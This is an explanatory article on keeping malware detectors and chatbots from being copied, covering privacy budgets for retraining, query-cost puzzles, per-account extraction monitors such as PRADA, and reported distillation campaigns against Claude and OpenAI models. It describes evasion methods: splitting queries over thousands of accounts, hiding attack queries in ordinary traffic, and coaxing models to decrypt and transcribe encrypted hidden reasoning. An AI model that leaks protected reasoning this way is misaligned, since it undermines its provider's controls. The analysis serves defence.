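| Everything so far, every month | 12 | 2.7 |
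| Everything so far, every week | 52 | 5.9 |
| Everything so far, every day | 365 | 17.9 |

Leaving δ aside, at ε = 0.75 the presence of a file can change the probability of any result by a factor of up to about 2. At 5.9 the factor is about 360, and at 17.9 it is about 57 million, which is too weak to be a useful guarantee. Simply adding the ε of 52 runs would give 39, so the accounting method already gives a much lower total. A vendor who wants a year of weekly runs to use no more of the privacy budget than one run has to divide each run's ρ by 52, which takes about seven times as much Gaussian noise. Daily runs take 19 times as much.

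Minnei and colleagues retrain on the full history but note that a long-running service could discard the oldest files. Discarding them would also limit each file's total privacy loss. With a four-week window, that total stays at 1.5 however long the service runs, compared with 14.6 after five years of weekly training on the full history.

The option with the least privacy loss is to train each run only on new files. *Stable-Plastic Subspace Construction for Differentially Private Continual LoRA* (2026) proves that this keeps the total loss at that of one run, for a method that trains small additions to a large model on a sequence of datasets. For example, the first 19 runs never use a file that arrives in week 20, and the twentieth run satisfies the privacy guarantee. Later runs use the twentieth model and other people's files, so for this file they count as post-processing, which adds no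 privacy loss.

This works only if each protected item appears in a single run. The proof doesn't directly cover a user who contributes records to several datasets. If a company submits one file a week and the vendor wants to hide whether the company took part at all, the total for the year is again 5.9.

Training only on new files also increases the effect of the noise. Joyce and colleagues' dataset has 50,500 files a week and 2,626,000 in its training year. If the vendor adds the same amount of noise to the sum of the gradients in both cases, the average over one week's files is 52 times as noisy as the average over the year's. The detector may also forget old malware. Haque and colleagues describe earlier work in which replay, or further training on stored old examples, reduced this forgetting in malware detectors. But each replay of a confidential file uses more of that file's privacy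 budget.

Research on private continual learning (learning from a sequence of datasets without retraining from scratch) mostly concerns other kinds of data. *Privacy Leakage via Output Label Space and Differentially Private Continual Learning* (2024) gives a general definition for sequences of tasks, but its experiments cover only datasets that don't overlap. The leak in its title could affect security products that name malware families. If a product adds a family name to its list of possible answers because one customer's file belonged to that family, the list reveals information about that customer, however much noise was added during training. A detector that answers only "malicious" or "benign" avoids this leak.

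*Forget What's Sensitive, Remember What Matters* (2025) sets a separate privacy budget for each token (roughly a word) based on how sensitive it seems. A spam filter might use this to protect account numbers more strongly than greetings, but the protection would depend on how well the vendor's software recognises sensitive words.

A vendor can also retrain less often. In *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025), a drift alarm triggered retraining of a network traffic classifier, and one retraining was sometimes enough for several months. Four runs a year on the full history would use ε = 1.5 of the privacy budget. But if the alarm examines confidential traffic, the timing of the updates reveals something about that traffic, so the alarm also needs a share of the budget. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) studies whether a retrained intrusion detector should replace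 the current one. A vendor can decide this by testing both on public data, but a test on confidential records also uses part of the budget.

Saul and colleagues avoided retraining. They ran files in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does, and had a language model write detection rules from the behaviour of known malware. The rules and the unchanged decision-tree detector together had an average F1 of 0.982 over the year, against 0.978 for a decision-tree detector that learned from a few new samples every month. But the sandbox can take five minutes or more per file. The rules also have no differential privacy, because the language model wrote each one from a single malware sample, and removing that sample could remove the rule. A vendor could use the method on public malware without harm, but it would be a poor choice for customers' confidential files.

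### Waiting for labels, examples and tests

Labelling probably delays updates more than any privacy tool does. *TESSERACT* cites an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, labelling all 71,988 apps in its two-year test would have taken 900 days. Labelling only the 709 apps with the least certain predictions would have taken nine days. Doing so raised the first detector's average F1 from 0.58 to 0.71, compared with 0.82 when every app was labelled. Joyce and colleagues waited at least 90 days after a file first appeared before fetching the antivirus results they used for labels, because many products are slow to recognise new malware.

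Picking the most uncertain files complicates the privacy accounting. If the vendor always labels the top 100, removing one confidential file from the pool also adds the 101st file to the training set. The training set then differs by two files instead of one, which raises the ε of a single run from 0.75 to about 1.5. Labelling every file above a fixed uncertainty score avoids this.

Private training adds a delay of its own when a new malware family has only a few examples. Zero-concentrated differential privacy limits how fast any detector can learn from them. If a detector would flag the family with probability q without any examples, then after training on k examples at a total cost of ρ it flags the family with a probability of at most

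exp(−(√ln(1/q) − k√ρ)²)

as long as the inner bracket is positive. This follows from the definition and isn't a published result about malware. With q = 1% and ρ = 0.01, five examples raise the probability to at most 6.7%, and reaching 90% takes at least 19. If the vendor has only five examples, includes them in every weekly run and continues each time from the previous model, reaching 90% takes at least 14 weeks.

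Of the 6,787 families that Joyce and colleagues counted in their training and test data, 3,124 had five files or fewer. But a starting probability of 1% is pessimistic. Saul and colleagues' detector caught about half of the malware from families it had never seen, even in its worst month, and with q = 50% the same five examples allow the probability to reach almost 90% after one run. The long delay therefore affects families that are rare, confidential and unlike anything the detector was trained on. When public samples exist, the vendor can train on them without noise.

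Updates cause a different problem for the boundary layer, which stores its answers so that nobody can average away the noise by repeating a query. If the vendor keeps the old answers after an update, malware that the old version passed will still pass, even if the new version recognises it. If the vendor clears them, every input near the boundary gets a new random answer. At the weaker setting of ε = 1, an attacker who sent the same input once a week would learn its true class with 99% confidence after nine weekly updates. At ε = 0.01, this would take almost three years of daily updates.

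The vendor also has to check the width of the noise zone, because a new boundary may run closer to customers' files. Joyce and colleagues' feature set has 2,568 numbers per file, so testing one width on their 303,000 benign test files takes up to 1.6 billion model evaluations. At a million evaluations a second, that takes 26 minutes, which is fast enough for a weekly update.

An encrypted detector needs more work. In a protocol like Delphi, the client and server use the current weights to prepare for future queries, so an update makes any unused preparation unusable. If the vendor has replaced ReLU with a polynomial, new weights may also produce values outside the range where the polynomial is close to ReLU, which changes some verdicts. The polynomial model gives nearly the same answers with or without encryption, so the vendor can test for this without encryption and then run a sample through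 the encrypted version. A sample of 1,000 files would take about two and a half hours at the 8.86 seconds per image that Njungle and colleagues measured for a small image network. This estimate comes from a different model and excludes any repairs, but it suggests that testing takes hours, while getting labels takes weeks or months.

### Falling behind malware and falling behind extraction

The complaint that privacy tools can't keep up with attackers combines the claim that a protected detector falls behind new malware with the claim that its protection falls behind new ways of copying the detector. A vendor could solve either problem without solving the other.

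*REPLICANT* (2026) shows such a separation for evasion attacks, in a three-year test of malware detectors. Regular retraining on newly labelled files gave the best detection over time, with an average F1 score of 49.8 out of 100. But attackers still succeeded 98.2% of the time when they could see the model and 88.5% of the time when they couldn't. Adversarial training cut their success almost to zero, but its F1 score was only 29.5. When the two methods were combined, attackers succeeded about 20% of the time. The experiment didn't involve copying, but there is no obvious reason why retraining on new malware should make a detector harder to copy.

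Protection can become outdated only where it depends on an assumption about the attacker. The boundary layer's designers tested it against attackers who probe the boundary and treat each answer as accurate, and query flooding appeared a year later. Delphi's proof is still correct for clients who follow the protocol, but clients who cheat could extract the weights, and a vendor can't ensure that all its clients are honest. The makers of trusted hardware exclude attackers with physical access, but the equipment for such attacks has since become cheap.

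A protection proven to work against a broad class of attackers can last a long time without maintenance. Differential privacy for training records covers every method of analysing a published model, including methods not yet invented, so a vendor doesn't have to update it when a new extraction attack appears. Muse likewise covers clients who deviate from the protocol in any way, so a new trick for manipulating messages doesn't require a new version, provided that the underlying cryptography holds. These are advantages over a monitor that looks for known patterns of probing. But neither guarantee prevents an attacker from copying the model's function from its answers.

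### Whether a stolen copy goes stale

Updates also work against the attacker, because a copy reproduces the detector as it was when they queried it. Each change the vendor makes afterwards may cause the copy's results to differ from the current detector's.

The seven-month test of AVHunter's surrogates gives this argument only modest support. Average agreement fell by about 1.6 percentage points, and the success rate of evasive files fell by about 7 points. Yang and colleagues also retested the harmless programs into which they had inserted bytes that trigger detection, and the share that set off false alarms fell from 91.00% to 83.79%. Some products showed larger drops, with evasion of ClamAV falling by 14.20 points and false alarms from Dr.Web by 18.27.

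Those tests used only old malware, but Minnei and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate for new malware. A perfect copy made at the start and never refreshed would behave like their detector without updates, which missed 43.4% of the Windows malware, while the detector with monthly updates missed 13.3%. So the updated detector would have caught at least 69% of the malware that the copy missed, and an attacker relying on the copy would have been wrong about those files. The break in their data makes this figure too favourable to the vendor, and the files were ordinary malware, not files that an attacker had optimised. Even so, the estimate suggests that copies become outdated faster on new malware than AVHunter's results indicate.

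But the attacker can refresh the copy with less effort than the vendor needs to retrain the detector, because the vendor needs experts to label new files while the attacker gets labels from the vendor's own product. At AVHunter's average of 1.91 seconds per malicious file, mapping the decisive bytes of 2,000 new files takes about an hour. The attacker can also check whether the copy needs refreshing by sending a few hundred files to the detector and comparing its answers with the copy's. Updating the detector helps most when something else limits the number of queries, because the attacker then has to use some of them on every new version.

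Frequent updates also use more of the privacy budget. Moving from monthly to weekly training on the full history makes an extracted copy outdated sooner, but it raises the yearly ε for customers' files from 2.7 to 5.9. Training only on new files, or changing signatures and thresholds that don't depend on confidential data, avoids this conflict.

### Attackers who don't make a copy

An attacker can train several models on public data and alter a malicious file until all of them classify it as benign, without querying the vendor's detector. The materials are easy to get. Joyce and colleagues released feature vectors for 3.2 million files, the code that computes them, and 14 trained classifiers so that other researchers could compare methods.

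Such a file is more likely to get through if the detectors share more weaknesses. Joyce and colleagues' data suggest that they share some. The researchers collected 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products on the scanning website VirusTotal had detected at first, and their own classifier struggled with the same files. It scored 0.57 on them, compared with 0.90 on malware from new families, on a measure where 1 means that a detector ranks every malicious file above every benign one. Both tests used the same benign files. The undetected files came from the whole collection period, including the year on which the classifier had trained, so their novelty alone doesn't explain the result.

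This is indirect evidence. The classifier was trained on labels based on the same antivirus products' later verdicts, which may account for some of the overlap. Nobody is known to have made those files by attacking a substitute model, and at least five products later flagged each of them. A detector with unusual features or good behavioural monitoring may also share fewer weaknesses with public detectors. The evasion rates of GAMMA and MalGuise in the AVHunter study don't measure this kind of attack, because both methods used surrogates that Yang and colleagues had trained on each product's answers.

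Other attackers test their files directly. Saul and colleagues cite research showing that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, read the results and keep changing the program until no product detects it. These queries go to the scanning service, and the vendor may not be able to tell who sent them.

An attacker who uses only substitute models never queries the vendor's detector, so noisy answers and encrypted inference have no effect. Hiding the parameters doesn't help either. Updating the detector helps less than it does against a stolen copy, because the substitute models never depended on the vendor's current version and the attacker can retrain them whenever new public samples appear. The vendor's remaining defences are ordinary improvements to detection, such as adversarial training, features that public datasets lack, and monitoring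 what a program does once it runs.

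## Limiting each account when attackers use thousands

A vendor that keeps its detector on its own servers can count each customer's queries, but the count is a poor guide to how much the customer has learned. A thousand ordinary emails reveal much less about the decision boundary than a thousand versions of one email. In 2022 Adam Dziedzic and others proposed using differential privacy to measure how much a customer's queries reveal, and requiring more computing time from customers whose queries reveal more. Their service uses differential privacy only for this measurement and adds no noise to its answers.

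### Pricing a query by its privacy cost

The meter relies on PATE, the private training method in which teacher models trained on separate data vote. The vendor keeps the teachers next to the real detector. In outline, a query then goes through these steps:

1. The customer sends a file. The server runs the detector but holds back the answer.
2. The teachers vote on the same file. A privacy accountant, which is software that adds up privacy losses, calculates how much of a privacy budget the vote would use if the vendor released it with noise.
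3. The server turns this cost into a puzzle. The customer has to find a number that, combined with a given text, produces a hash starting with k zero bits. (A hash function scrambles its input unpredictably, so the only way to find such a number is trial and error.)
4. The customer's software finds a number and returns it. The server checks it with a single calculation and releases the exact answer.

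Solving a puzzle that requires k zeros takes 2^k tries on average. At a million tries a second, ten zeros take about a millisecond and twenty take about a second. Making a puzzle 100 times harder requires only six or seven more zeros.

The privacy loss from a query depends on how evenly the teachers split. Suppose 100 teachers vote and the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 10. If 98 of them call a file benign, the noise would change the winner less than once in 100 billion votes. One training record can affect only one teacher, so it makes almost no difference to the result. If the teachers split 52 to 48, the noise would change the winner 39% of the time, and a single record matters much more. Close votes are most likely on inputs that are near the decision boundary or unlike the training data, and many extraction attacks query such inputs.

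Dziedzic's group reported that the puzzles multiplied attackers' computing effort by up to 100 and honest users' by up to two. An attacker who sends ordinary files would get about the same meter reading as a customer, and so would do about as much computing, while a customer who sends a harmless but unusual program would get a hard puzzle.

If a puzzle's difficulty depends only on the query, an attacker must do the same total work from one account as from a thousand. Per-account limits lack this advantage. A vendor would lose part of it by making puzzles harder as each account's running total grows, because a new account starts from zero. But attackers can solve puzzles in parallel. A hundredfold slowdown would stretch AVHunter's three days of queries to about nine months on one computer, but to less than a day on 300 computers.

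### Watching one account at a time

Other defences try to recognise an attack from its queries. PRADA, which Mika Juuti and others published in 2018, is the best-known detector of this kind. For each new input, it records the distance to the nearest earlier input from the same account that got the same answer. For natural inputs, these distances tend to follow a bell curve. An attacker who makes new inputs by slightly altering old ones produces many distances of nearly the same size, and a standard statistical test can detect this departure from the bell curve.

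The test needs a minimum number of queries to give a meaningful result, which *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) sets at 50 per account. A threshold search with ten queries would not reach that minimum. AVHunter's average of 67 queries per malicious file exceeds it, but the attacker could stay below it by splitting the queries between two accounts.

In a study presented at a military communications conference in May 2026, Schwarzer and colleagues, most of whom work for the defence company Thales, copied a classifier of handwritten digits with 2,500 queries. They did this first from a single account and then from 400 accounts taking turns, so each sent six or seven queries. They also tried a version of PRADA that pools queries from all accounts. In the table, recall and precision refer to attack queries.

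| Attack and detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One account | 46.2% | 100% |
| 400 accounts, each checked separately | 0% | – |
| 400 accounts, pooled | 83.1% | 100% |
| 400 accounts, pooled, with 99% ordinary queries mixed in | 99.3% | 1.0% |

The attacker could have kept each account below 50 queries with 52 accounts instead of 400. Pooling the accounts countered this spreading of queries until the attacker added ordinary traffic.

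If 99% of queries are ordinary, a detector that flags every query has 100% recall and 1% precision. The pooled detector in the last row came so close to these figures that it must have flagged nearly everything, so it could no longer distinguish an attack from normal use.

Still, the attacker had to send 99 ordinary queries for each useful one, about the same hundredfold increase as the puzzles achieved at best. Even a small charge per query makes this disguise expensive. The false alarms also do less harm than one would expect from the precision figure, because the ordinary queries came from the attacker's own accounts and blocking them would hurt no customer. But a pooled alarm doesn't identify which accounts to block, and in a real service it would also flag other people's queries.

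The experiment covers one old detector and one simple dataset, so it doesn't rule out a better pooled detector. Schwarzer and colleagues recommend considering what information queries extract given everything sent before, which Dziedzic's meter already does in part. But a meter that pools all accounts would keep rising even without an attack, because honest customers together learn a great deal about a detector, even though they don't share what they learn with each other.

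Yan and colleagues' adaptive noise budget would also suffer from split accounts, and with encrypted queries the server couldn't run PRADA at all.

### Copying chatbots on a large scale

The largest reported campaigns using many accounts targeted large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Companies call this kind of copying distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Distillation is a normal way to make a smaller version of one's own model, and the dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

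The campaigns against chatbots are good evidence about how attackers get around account limits, but poor evidence about how hard a malware detector is to copy, because the two targets are very different. An antivirus verdict carries at most one bit, while a thousand-word reply can carry thousands. Distillers want skills such as programming, which they can learn from the content of the replies without searching for a decision boundary. They usually want a great many replies, whereas an evader may need a few hundred verdicts on one file. A chatbot's provider also runs every query on its own servers, while a scanner on a customer's machine may report none to the vendor.

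Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accuses the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying its Claude models. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or an average of about 670 per account. A limit of 1,000 queries would have left the average account untouched. (Usage varied widely. Moonshot had over 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts, which is at least several thousand each.)

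Many of these accounts belonged to proxy services, which resell access to models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time and mixed the distillers' queries with those of unrelated customers. As in the digit experiment, ordinary traffic hides the attacker's queries, but here the other customers produce that traffic, so the attacker doesn't have to.

MiniMax ran by far the largest campaign, with over 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A security vendor that hopes to make stolen copies obsolete by updating its detector should expect some attackers to react as quickly.

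Anthropic traced the campaigns mainly through evidence about the accounts, such as internet addresses, request metadata and shared payment methods. It also noticed tens of thousands of variations of similar prompts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, though any one of them would have looked harmless. Anthropic made the attribution itself, and it concerns competitors. Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

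The campaign that OpenAI disrupted in July spread its queries much more thinly. Tom's Hardware reports 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, an average of fewer than four each. That few requests would not be enough on their own to trigger a detector that waits for 50 queries from one account. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that further investigation found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users. OpenAI linked the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether everyone involved belonged to a single group.

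These users wanted the model's hidden reasoning, the text it writes while working toward an answer. OpenAI encrypts this text and sends it to the customer's software, which returns it with each request so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it. Some users copied an encrypted block from one conversation into another and asked the model there to decrypt and transcribe it. OpenAI says that nobody broke the encryption. The weak point was the model's answers, as it is in encrypted inference.

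Independent researchers had found related weaknesses. In early July they gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model wrote it out in plain text. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and couldn't repeat the attacks after the companies acknowledged their report.

### How the companies responded

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited "early evidence" that new measures had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic's own estimate appears to refer to hidden reasoning, since The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic can only measure extraction it has detected, so the figure may not account for distillers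 who evaded detection by changing their methods.

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* divides the measures into three groups. Anthropic restricts the movement of reasoning data between accounts and blocks extraction attempts with a two-stage classifier. It also bans accounts, caps usage and bills customers for blocked queries. The billing somewhat resembles Dziedzic's puzzles, with money in place of computing time, but it applies only to queries the classifier has already caught.

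Anthropic's protection against copying Claude also affects honest customers. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, even when Claude produced no answer, and that several developers had to change their software. Anthropic puts the false positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to single requests, fewer than 1,000 of every million legitimate requests are blocked. Clubic adds that the company doesn't know how long the protection will withstand new methods.

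OpenAI tested its defences with automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that the average success rate of attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the success rate for reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OpenAI reported all these figures about its own products, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the change in model.

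At a success rate of 54%, July's 16,000 requests would have recovered about 8,600 pieces of reasoning, compared with 32 at 0.2%. That is a large improvement if the lower rate holds for each new attempt. But the average can be low even when one method works reliably, and an attacker who finds such a method will reuse it.

OpenAI still has to ban accounts. According to Asianet Newsable, it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week and shares signs of attack with other AI companies. Sharing helps against distillers who spread their queries over several services.

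None of these measures is differential privacy or secure computation. Training with differential privacy would still leave the skills that distillers want available in the model's replies, and secure inference would hide the queries from the classifiers. The reasoning is protected by ordinary encryption of stored text, which OpenAI's server decrypts before the model uses it.

A malware detector that gives only verdicts has no hidden reasoning to lock away. The nearest equivalent is the score in Proofpoint's email headers.

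### Whether hacking skills transfer

OpenAI warns that a model trained on many of a chatbot's harmless answers about programming and defensive security may learn skills that are also useful for attacks, without the chatbot's safeguards. A filter that looks only for harmful requests would miss this copying, because no single request is harmful.

OpenAI trained copies of one pretrained "student" model on a "teacher" model's work. Some students learned from what users normally see: the teacher's final answers, summaries of its reasoning and its use of tools. Others also learned from the teacher's exact reasoning. After the first round of training, this second group generally did better on cybersecurity tests, Asianet Newsable reports.

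The advantage mostly disappeared with further training. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that these students stayed ahead only when they could use the largest amount of computing tested, while students trained on summaries did better at smaller amounts. OpenAI still concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit how much hacking skill a copy acquires.

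That conclusion seems fair for attackers with plenty of computing power, but the results hardly show that hiding the reasoning keeps hacking skills from spreading. Both groups of students learned from the teacher, so the comparison measures only what exact reasoning adds to the visible material. It doesn't measure how much a student learns from the visible material alone, which no company can hide from paying customers.

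The Tribune reports Anthropic's claim that the Chinese company Zhipu extracted cyber skills from American models to develop GLM-5.3. It also reports that a US centre rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weights model (one whose parameters anyone can download) to date. That rating measures the model's capability and doesn't prove that Zhipu copied other models.

### Ten defences against six attacks

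Company figures are difficult to compare because each company tests its own system in its own way. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put ten defences and six attacks on language models into one benchmark, released in October, in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* The benchmark shows how much a defence's success can depend on the attack, but it has no direct results for differential privacy or secure computation because neither is among the ten defences.

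In the main tests of defences, an attacker sent 1,000 queries to a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the replies. One attack, SeqKD, drew its prompts from a fixed collection, 80% of which were real users' instructions. Another, QEDKS, started with three questions and generated the other 997 from templates and follow-ups. The table shows the share of 50-query batches that three detectors flagged.

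| Detector | SeqKD | QEDKS | Ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

MMD and SEAT flagged every batch of generated prompts but almost none of the batches of natural prompts. They were evidently detecting unusually written questions, so an attacker can avoid them by sending ordinary ones. PRADA flagged only one of the 40 attack batches. Its false alarm rate of 25% is unreliable because it is based on only four ordinary batches.

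These conditions also favour a detector, since each batch contained only attack queries or only ordinary ones. A real attacker could spread the generated prompts over many accounts and mix them with other traffic, as the proxy networks did.

Three other defences alter the replies to make them less useful for training. One of them, ADS, lowered the accuracy of the QEDKS copy from 63.3% to 59.8%. In the other eight combinations of defence and attack, the copy's accuracy changed by at most 1.1 percentage points, and in two it rose slightly.

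The benchmark may understate what a good defence could do, because its attackers gained little from extra queries. In separate tests with Llama models, copies made with SeqKD scored 60.7% after 100 queries, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000. The copies began as capable language models, so these tests leave little room for extraction to improve them or for a defence to limit that improvement. A malware surrogate trained from scratch would depend far more on the target's answers.

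The remaining defences try to prove copying afterwards, and they did poorly too. One, called Radioactivity, hides a statistical mark in the replies and looks for it in a suspected copy. For QEDKS, the evidence of the mark was equally strong whether the copy had trained on marked or unmarked replies, so a provider relying on it could falsely accuse someone. Liu and colleagues also had attackers paraphrase or translate the marked replies before training on them, which weakened some of the evidence but made the copies less like the original. In most tests there was little evidence to remove.

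DuFFin compares a suspect model's answers to 508 test questions with the original model's, without altering the original's replies. Liu and colleagues tested it on three copies and four models that weren't copies. It scored 0.167 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. An official Qwen model of the same generation had the highest agreement with the original, 70.5%, while two of the copies had only about 25%. A model that answers the questions well will often match a strong original, whether or not it was trained on the original's replies.
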